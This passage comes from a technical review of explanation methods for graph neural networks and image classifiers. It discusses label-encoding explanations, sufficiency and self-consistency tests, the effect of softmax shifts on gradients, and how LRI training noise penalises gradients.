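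Azzolin and colleagues also show where small explanations work well. If a graph is positive because it contains a certain motif, the smallest explanation guarantees the prediction no matter which other parts of the original graph are kept with it. This covers many chemical tasks, but only for positive graphs, because a molecule that is negative because it lacks a chemical group has no part that shows the absence.

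### Selections that encode the answer

The proof about smallest explanations assumes that the classifier labels every subgraph correctly. In practice, the selector and classifier are trained together, so the selector can learn to encode the label in its choice of features, and the classifier can learn to decode it.

Suppose an input has two features, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the label is 1 exactly when they differ. Both features are decisive, but neither says anything about the label by itself. A selector that may display only one of them can use this rule:

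| x₁ | x₂ | Label | Displayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | x₂ = 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | x₁ = 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | x₁ = 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | x₂ = 1 |

The classifier outputs 1 when it receives x₁ and 0 when it receives x₂, ignoring the value. It is always right, but someone who didn't know this code could only guess the label from the displayed value. Displaying both features would be more honest, but it would double any penalty on the number of features, so training for short explanations favours the code.

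*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) shows that popular methods permit this because they train the selector and the classifier together. The paper's test, EVAL-X, uses a separate classifier that learns to predict the label from any subset of the features. Given only x₁ = 0, such a classifier would assign each label a probability of one half, showing that the selection contains no evidence. A companion method, REAL-X, trains the selector with a classifier of this kind, so the selector gains nothing from a private code.

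Graph networks have the same weakness. *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) describes graphs that contain red and blue nodes, plus one green and one violet node. A graph is positive if it has more blue nodes than red ones, and the green and violet nodes are irrelevant. A selector can count the red and blue nodes, then display the violet node for a positive graph and the green node for a negative one. The classifier then only needs to recognise the displayed node's colour. Another model could swap green and violet and be just as accurate.

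They prove that GSAT, LRI, GMT-lin and two other networks can reach the lowest possible loss with explanations like these. For LRI, the theorem shows only that the objective allows this, not that it usually happens. The theorem assumes that every node's score is either 1 or a fixed low value, which is closer to how LRI-Bernoulli works than LRI-Gaussian. But LRI-Bernoulli's noise should disrupt the code, because with the default keep-probability of 0.5, the undisplayed node would remain in half of the training passes and the classifier would then receive both colours.

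Azzolin and colleagues tested whether networks can learn such codes by training GSAT and two other networks to display irrelevant parts of the input, such as the background of handwritten digits or the punctuation in a sentence. The networks usually learned to do this with little or no loss of accuracy. In a further experiment, networks displayed nearly the same features that human annotators had marked, while also relying on others that they left out. High agreement with human annotation therefore does not rule out that a network also relies on features it does not display.

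Standard fidelity tests can miss these codes. For example, the model displays the green node for a negative graph with three red nodes and two blue ones. Keeping only the green node leaves no red or blue nodes to count. The selector treats this as a tie and displays green again, so the prediction stays negative and the explanation passes as sufficient.

Azzolin and colleagues' alternative, the extension sufficiency test (EST), keeps the displayed part and adds back different parts of the original graph. If it adds the violet node and the two blue nodes, blue outnumbers red, so the selector switches to violet, the prediction changes and the test rejects the explanation. For GSAT models trained to mislead on the red-and-blue task, EST rejected 49% of explanations, while a test that kept only the displayed part rejected 12%. However, EST can also reject a faithful explanation if the prediction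 changes only because a partial graph is unlike the training data.

Networks that were not trained to mislead also gave misleading explanations. On graphs made from handwritten digits, SMGNN classified 86.8% correctly, but its agreement score was 43.2 and EST rejected 99.5% of its explanations, some of which showed only background. On the same data, GSAT classified 94.7% correctly, its agreement score was 82.5, and EST rejected 2.4% of its explanations. But EST rejected 65% of GSAT's explanations on MUTAG, so GSAT is not reliably safe either. A low rejection rate can also be uninformative. On movie-review sentences, EST rejected none of GSAT's explanations because GSAT displayed the entire sentence.

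Azzolin and colleagues tuned the networks to give short explanations, which probably made codes more common. They did not run these experiments on LRI. They note that others have found similar failures in text models that select words as reasons, and in concept bottleneck models, which predict named concepts and then predict the label from them.

Label encoding also affects what a post-hoc method can reveal about a self-interpretable model. In the red-and-blue example, the classifier responds to green and violet, so a faithful post-hoc explanation of the classifier alone would mark the same irrelevant nodes as the built-in explanation. Only an explanation of the selector and classifier together could show that the prediction depends on red and blue. If a post-hoc method examined only the classifier of an LRI model, its agreement with the built-in explanation is therefore a much weaker check.

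### Explanations that change on a second pass

Another test gives a model its own explanation as input and checks whether the model selects the same part again. In *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It*, Tai and colleagues propose a correction that relies on such a second pass, in which annotated links mostly keep their scores.

To explain this stability, Tai and colleagues propose that the selector learns a fixed high or low signal for some links and scores only the others by their surroundings. The decisive links need a stable high score for the prediction to be correct. Their experiments with SMGNN fit this account. Annotated links kept their scores when neighbouring scores changed under a weak penalty on explanation size, but became more sensitive to their surroundings than the other links under the strongest penalty.

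The correction, which lowers the scores of unstable links, raised agreement with the decisive features in all 16 combinations of four networks and four datasets. The largest gain was from 83.5 to 87.4, and many gains were below one point. The effect on faithfulness was mixed. For GAT, which takes its scores from attention, agreement on a dataset of mutagenic molecules rose from 91.7 to 93.1, but error on a sufficiency test also rose, from 0.4% to 1.2%. An explanation can therefore match the decisive features better even as it becomes less faithful to what the model uses.

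Networks can also be trained to give consistent explanations. Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consistency Improves the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*, train a network as usual, then freeze the part that computes node representations and fine-tune the rest with an added penalty on the difference between the first and second explanations. In their examples, five separately trained networks gave more similar explanations after this step, and those explanations looked more like the human annotation.

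Tai and colleagues present self-consistency as a consequence of faithfulness, but the claim that self-consistency implies faithfulness is more secure. If a model selects the same part when given the full input and when given that part alone, and its classifier sees only the selected part, the classifier must give the same prediction both times. The explanation is then sufficient, meaning that keeping it alone preserves the prediction. A sufficient explanation may still not be self-consistent, because a model may reach the same prediction from two different selections.

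However, self-consistency does not rule out a code. In the red-and-blue task, suppose the selector displays a green or violet node depending on its count, but repeats its input when that input is a single green or violet node. Its explanations would be self-consistent and the added penalty would be zero, even though the prediction depends entirely on nodes the model never displays.

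## How post-hoc explanations can improve without a change in what decides the prediction

A post-hoc method can match the decisive features better on a self-interpretable model than on a standard one, even if both models rely on the same features. Zhu and colleagues treat post-hoc explanations as evidence of what a model is sensitive to. But some post-hoc methods also respond to properties of a network that don't affect its predictions, and training can change those properties.

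### The same predictions with different gradients

A classifier usually computes a raw score, or logit, for each class and converts the logits to probabilities with the softmax function. If zᵢ is the logit for class i, the probability of that class is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

Suppose we add the same function g(x) of the input x to every logit. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that the probabilities stay the same, because a common factor cancels:

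exp(zᵢ + g) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ + g) = exp(g) exp(zᵢ) / [exp(g) Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)] = pᵢ.

However, the gradient of each logit changes from ∇zᵢ to ∇zᵢ + ∇g. Since g can be any smooth function, the logit gradients can be made to highlight any features.

Take two networks that classify molecules using two numbers, x₁ for a carbonyl group and x₂ for a ring. Network A has a positive logit of 2x₁ and a negative logit of 0. Network B adds 5x₂ to both. For a molecule with x₁ = x₂ = 1, the results are:

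| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Positive and negative logits | 2 and 0 | 7 and 5 |
| Probability of the positive class | 0.881 | 0.881 |
| Gradient of the positive logit (carbonyl, ring) | 2, 0 | 2, 5 |
| Gradient of the probability (carbonyl, ring) | 0.21, 0 | 0.21, 0 |

The ring never affects either network's predictions, yet a gradient method applied to the positive logit would rank it first for network B. Masking has the same problem if it measures the change in the logit, because removing the ring lowers network B's positive logit from 7 to 2. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore recommend that removal tests record changes in probability or accuracy. The benchmark's fidelity scores count correct predictions, so this problem does not affect them.

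*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the problem on VGG19, an image network. After an alteration that left the probabilities unchanged, GradCAM maps computed from the logits consistently highlighted the upper left corner of the image, while maps computed from the probabilities stayed the same.

In a classifier with a single logit z, by contrast, the probability is 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), so adding any nonzero amount to z changes the prediction. The gradient of the probability is p(1 − p)∇z, which ranks the features in the same order as the gradient of the logit. All four benchmark tasks have two classes, so one logit would be enough.

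The softmax identity shows that the second premise can fail, but even with two logits it would not explain why agreement rises on LRI models. Cross-entropy depends only on the probabilities, with or without noise, so it does not penalize a shift shared by both logits in either LRI or standard training.

Gradients can also mislead when there is only one logit. Srinivas and Fleuret give the example of adding a tiny, rapidly oscillating wave to the loss. The same can be done to a logit. Adding 0.001 × sin(10,000x) changes the logit by at most 0.001 but can change its gradient by up to 10. The new gradient correctly describes the effect of extremely small changes in x but is almost useless for predicting the effect of larger ones.

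Another weakness of Gradient×Input is that its scores can depend on how pixel values are encoded. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) shows this with two networks that recognise handwritten digits. One takes pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other from −1 to 0, but they compute the same function of the image. Although their gradients are identical, their Gradient×Input scores differ. For example, if a black pixel has a gradient of 3, its score is 0 in the first network and −3 in the second. Integrated Gradients has the same problem with a baseline of zero, but not with a black image as the baseline.

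A molecule's position has no natural zero either. A network that uses only distances between atoms gives the same prediction wherever the molecule is, but its Gradient×Input scores change when the whole molecule moves. Miao and colleagues centre every input, so the zero is chosen consistently, but the choice is still arbitrary.

### Changing only the final classifier

Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Probe* how much explanations can depend on a small part of a network. They froze the weights of networks that had already learned to represent photographs, then trained a new final classifier, or probe, on the representations. They applied the same explanation methods to each combination of network and probe.

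They scored the explanations with the grid test that Böhle and colleagues had applied to B-cos networks. This test measures the share of positive importance that falls on the correct photograph.

One demonstration used two linear probes that give identical probabilities for every image. The probes differ only in that one has the same fixed vector added to the weights of every class, and softmax cancels this shift. Both were explained with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the prediction score back through the network. The explanation scored 65.7% for one probe and 11.9% for the other. Because the predictions are the same, this gap cannot come from a difference in what decides them.

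Gairola and colleagues then compared two losses for training a probe, softmax cross-entropy and binary cross-entropy (BCE). Softmax cross-entropy does not change when all the logits shift by the same amount. BCE treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question, so a shift that raises the logits of the wrong classes increases the loss. They expected BCE to favour evidence specific to one class over evidence that all classes share.

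The table gives grid scores, in per cent, for ResNet-50 networks originally trained with labels:

| Explanation | Standard network, cross-entropy | Standard network, BCE | B-cos network, cross-entropy | B-cos network, BCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in | – | – | 15 | 87 |
| LRP | 9 | 32 | – | – |
| Integrated Gradients | 14 | 28 | 24 | 86 |
| Gradient×Input | 10 | 18 | 15 | 65 |
| GradCAM | 16 | 42 | 14 | 72 |

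Accuracy barely differed between the probes, at 75.5% and 75.6% for the standard network and 72.4% and 73.7% for the B-cos network. Even the B-cos network's built-in explanation depended on the probe. A network designed to be interpretable can therefore give poor explanations if the training of its last layer leaves the logits free to shift.

BCE also helped when the original network had learned without class labels. For a standard ResNet-50 trained with DINO, which learns from unlabelled images, the LRP score rose from 52% to 92%. For CLIP, which learns from images and their captions, it rose from 19% to 51%. Among networks trained without class labels, Gradient×Input and GradCAM improved consistently only on B-cos networks. Gains on vision transformers depended on the explanation method. On a transformer trained with labels, BCE raised one method's score by 15.7 percentage points and two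 others' by less than one point.

Better localisation did not always come with greater faithfulness. Gairola and colleagues also deleted pixels, starting with those the explanation ranked lowest, and checked how stable the predictions were. On standard networks, BCE gave consistently more stable predictions only when LRP ranked the pixels, and the results for other explainers were mixed.

Unlike the pair in the demonstration, the two trained probes also compute different functions. A linear probe can only reweight features that the frozen network supplies, but reweighting can change which features decide a prediction. One probe might recognise a husky mainly by a feature that responds to fur and another by one that responds to snow. Some of the improvement in the table may therefore come from a real change in which features decide the prediction. Subtracting the average weight vector from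 every class's weights would remove the arbitrary shift from a cross-entropy probe without changing its predictions. Any gap that remained between the probes would have another cause.

More complex probes make it even harder to infer from localisation what a network relies on. On the standard DINO network, replacing the linear BCE probe with three B-cos layers raised accuracy from 70.6% to 73.1% and the grid score of Integrated Gradients from 70% to 89%. Ordinary layers also raised accuracy but often lowered the grid scores, meaning that the explanations became worse at locating the object.

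### When another network's gradients give a better explanation

If logit gradients can be arbitrary, it is puzzling that they are often informative. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that a logit implicitly describes how likely an input is, given its class. If all classes are equally common, this reading gives

log p(x | class i) = zᵢ(x) + constant.

The gradient of the logit then shows which changes would make the input more typical of its class. These can include changes, such as sharpening the image, that would make it more typical of every class and so don't help tell the classes apart.

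To test this idea, they trained four versions of an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. One was standard, and one had a penalty on the size of its logit gradients. A third was trained to bring its implied distribution of images closer to the real one, and the fourth to move it further away. They used each network's gradients to find the least important pixels, replaced those pixels with the image's average value, and measured accuracy. The gradient penalty and the closer match to real images gave the best results, and the reverse training gave the worst.

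A network with small gradients might tolerate altered pixels better. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore repeated the test with all four sets of gradients but classified the altered images with the standard network only. The penalised network's gradients were better than the standard network's own gradients at identifying pixels that the standard network could do without.

This result bears directly on the second premise because the standard network already relied on some pixels more than others, but its own gradients were a poor guide to which ones. Training with a gradient penalty can produce a clearer map of features that a standard network also uses. The two networks may therefore rely on much the same features even if the map matches the decisive features better after training. The test is coarse, though. Replacing background pixels does little harm to most competent networks, so a map that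 cleanly outlines the object would score well even if the networks used different parts of it.

Training a network to be robust to small input changes can also alter which features it relies on. Srinivas and Fleuret cite several studies in which adversarial training, which uses inputs altered slightly to cause mistakes, produced gradients that look more like the object. The gradients may be clearer because the network responds more smoothly to the same features, because it relies on different features, or both.

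Adding noise during training can switch which feature a classifier relies on. Suppose a feature x₁ is 1 for positive inputs and −1 for negative ones, while a second feature x₂ is 0.1 for positive inputs and −0.1 for negative ones. Either feature predicts the label perfectly, so a standard classifier could use x₂ alone, with log-odds of 80x₂. Log-odds above zero mean a positive prediction. If we add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to both features during training, the best classifier for the noisy inputs has log-odds of 8x₁ + 0.8x₂, so it relies mostly on x₁.

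For a clean positive input, the log-odds are 8 before noise training and 8.08 after it, so the predictions are nearly identical. But setting x₁ to zero has no effect on the original classifier and lowers the noise-trained classifier's log-odds from 8.08 to 0.08. Here the gradients moved from x₂ to x₁ because the classifier's reliance moved, and a gradient method would show the change correctly.

### Noise as a penalty on gradients

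LRI-Gaussian trains its classifier on displaced points, which amounts to a penalty on some of the gradients that post-hoc methods later measure. To see why, let r be the clean positions of all points and ℓ(r) the cross-entropy. Suppose the noise at point v has variance sᵥ in every direction. For a small displacement ε,

ℓ(r + ε) ≈ ℓ(r) + εᵀ∇ℓ + ½ εᵀHε,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of ℓ. The displacements average zero, so the term with the gradient disappears on average. They are also independent between points, which leaves

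average loss ≈ ℓ(r) + ½ Σᵥ sᵥ tr(Hᵥ).

Here Hᵥ contains the second derivatives with respect to the position of v, and tr sums its diagonal entries. Srinivas and Fleuret use the same expansion to estimate second derivatives from noisy inputs.

With two classes, let z be the log-odds of the positive class, p its probability and y the label (1 or 0). Differentiating the cross-entropy twice gives

Hᵥ = p(1 − p) ∇ᵥz ∇ᵥzᵀ + (p − y) ∇ᵥ²z,

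and therefore

average loss ≈ ℓ(r) + ½ p(1 − p) Σᵥ sᵥ |∇ᵥz|² + ½ (p − y) Σᵥ sᵥ tr(∇ᵥ²z).

The middle term penalises the squared gradient at each point in proportion to the noise there. The last term depends on the curvature of z and can raise or lower the loss. It averages to zero over the labels if p equals the true probability of a positive label for that input. Otherwise it also affects training, so the gradient penalty is only part of the noise's effect.

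Suppose p = 0.88 and two points both have a gradient of length 1. An irrelevant point with a noise variance of 1 adds about 0.053 to the loss, while a decisive point with a variance of 0.1 adds about 0.005. The classifier can reduce the loss most by becoming less sensitive to the position of the irrelevant point. Training also pushes the interpreter to remove noise where the classifier needs a large gradient. These two adjustments reinforce each other, so gradients should concentrate on the points with little noise. If those are the decisive points, gradient explainers will agree better with the annotation.

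The approximation requires small displacements, and LRI's default noise seems small enough. Miao and colleagues rescaled the coordinates so that the default standard deviation roughly matched the 5th or 10th percentile of the coordinates' absolute values. For SynMol, this corresponds to 0.07 or 0.1 in the original units. If those units are ångströms, as is usual for molecules, this is less than a tenth of the length of a carbon–carbon single bond, which is about 1.5 ångströms. However, the formula leaves out the jumps that occur when a displaced point gets new neighbours.

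If an LRI-Gaussian model has small gradients at irrelevant points, moving those points slightly barely affects its output, but the output may still depend on whether the points are present. The networks that Miao and colleagues used add up the representations of all points, so they can count atoms. Suppose a model's log-odds include 3 for a carbonyl group and 0.2 for each carbon atom in a ring. Moving a ring atom slightly changes nothing, so its coordinate gradient is zero, but deleting a six-carbon ring lowers the log-odds by 1.2. LRI-Gaussian never deletes atoms during training, so its noise does not discourage this reliance.

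LRI training doesn't use post-hoc methods, but its penalty affects the gradients that some of them measure, which also makes those methods a less independent check on the built-in explanation. If the interpreter wrongly keeps a chlorine atom clean and adds noise to the carbonyl group, training will preserve the gradient at the chlorine and suppress the one at the carbonyl group, so the built-in and gradient explanations will both mark the chlorine. On SynMol and ActsTrack, Miao and colleagues used the same encoder for the interpreter and the classifier, which ties the two explanations more closely.

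### Comparing the prediction with the measured gains

This penalty may have raised the post-hoc scores, but that is an inference from the training objective, and Zhu and colleagues did not test it. If it is correct, Gradient×Input and Integrated Gradients, which use coordinate gradients, should improve more on LRI-Gaussian models than on LRI-Bernoulli models. This inference gives no reason to expect mask-based explainers to improve on LRI-Gaussian models.

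The ActsTrack results for coordinate gradients fit this explanation well, since both methods gained about 8 points with LRI-Gaussian and almost nothing with LRI-Bernoulli. The penalty should matter most on ActsTrack, because its hits have no features except their positions.

This explanation fits the SynMol results less well, because both methods also improved with LRI-Bernoulli, which doesn't change atom positions. Atoms in SynMol also have a type, and coordinate gradients don't measure its effect.

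Deletion noise has its own penalty, which may explain the SynMol gains. Let qᵥ be the probability of keeping atom v, and Dᵥ the change in log-odds when it is deleted. If the effects of deleting different atoms roughly add up, their random deletion increases the average loss by about

½ p(1 − p) Σᵥ qᵥ(1 − qᵥ) Dᵥ².

The factor qᵥ(1 − qᵥ) is 0.25 for an atom kept half the time and 0.09 for one kept 90% of the time. LRI-Bernoulli therefore discourages reliance on the presence of atoms that it often deletes. In Miao and colleagues' implementation, deleting an atom blocks the messages it sends to its neighbours. A classifier that learns to depend less on those messages may also respond less to the atom's position. If this explanation is right, the gains on SynMol reflect a real fall in reliance on irrelevant atoms, as Zhu and colleagues concluded. The explanation doesn't account for why the same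 training barely changed the coordinate-gradient scores on ActsTrack.

The results for mask-based explainers fit this explanation only in part. On LRI-Gaussian models, GNNExplainer scored at chance level on both datasets, and PGExplainer did much worse on SynMol than it had on standard models. PGExplainer's average rose on ActsTrack, but only because it recovered from its failure on EGNN. On LRI-Bernoulli models, GNNExplainer's scores rose for some architectures and fell for others, although the deletion penalty would suggest clearer gains.

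GradCAM and GNNLRP use a network's internal values, so a penalty on coordinate gradients should affect them less directly. With LRI-Gaussian, GradCAM's scores rose in some cases and fell in others. GNNLRP's scores rose on EGNN and DGCNN in both datasets, which is better evidence of a real shift towards the decisive features. On ActsTrack, GNNLRP's average gain on those two architectures was about half that of Gradient×Input, but it had less room to improve because its scores on the standard models were already much higher.
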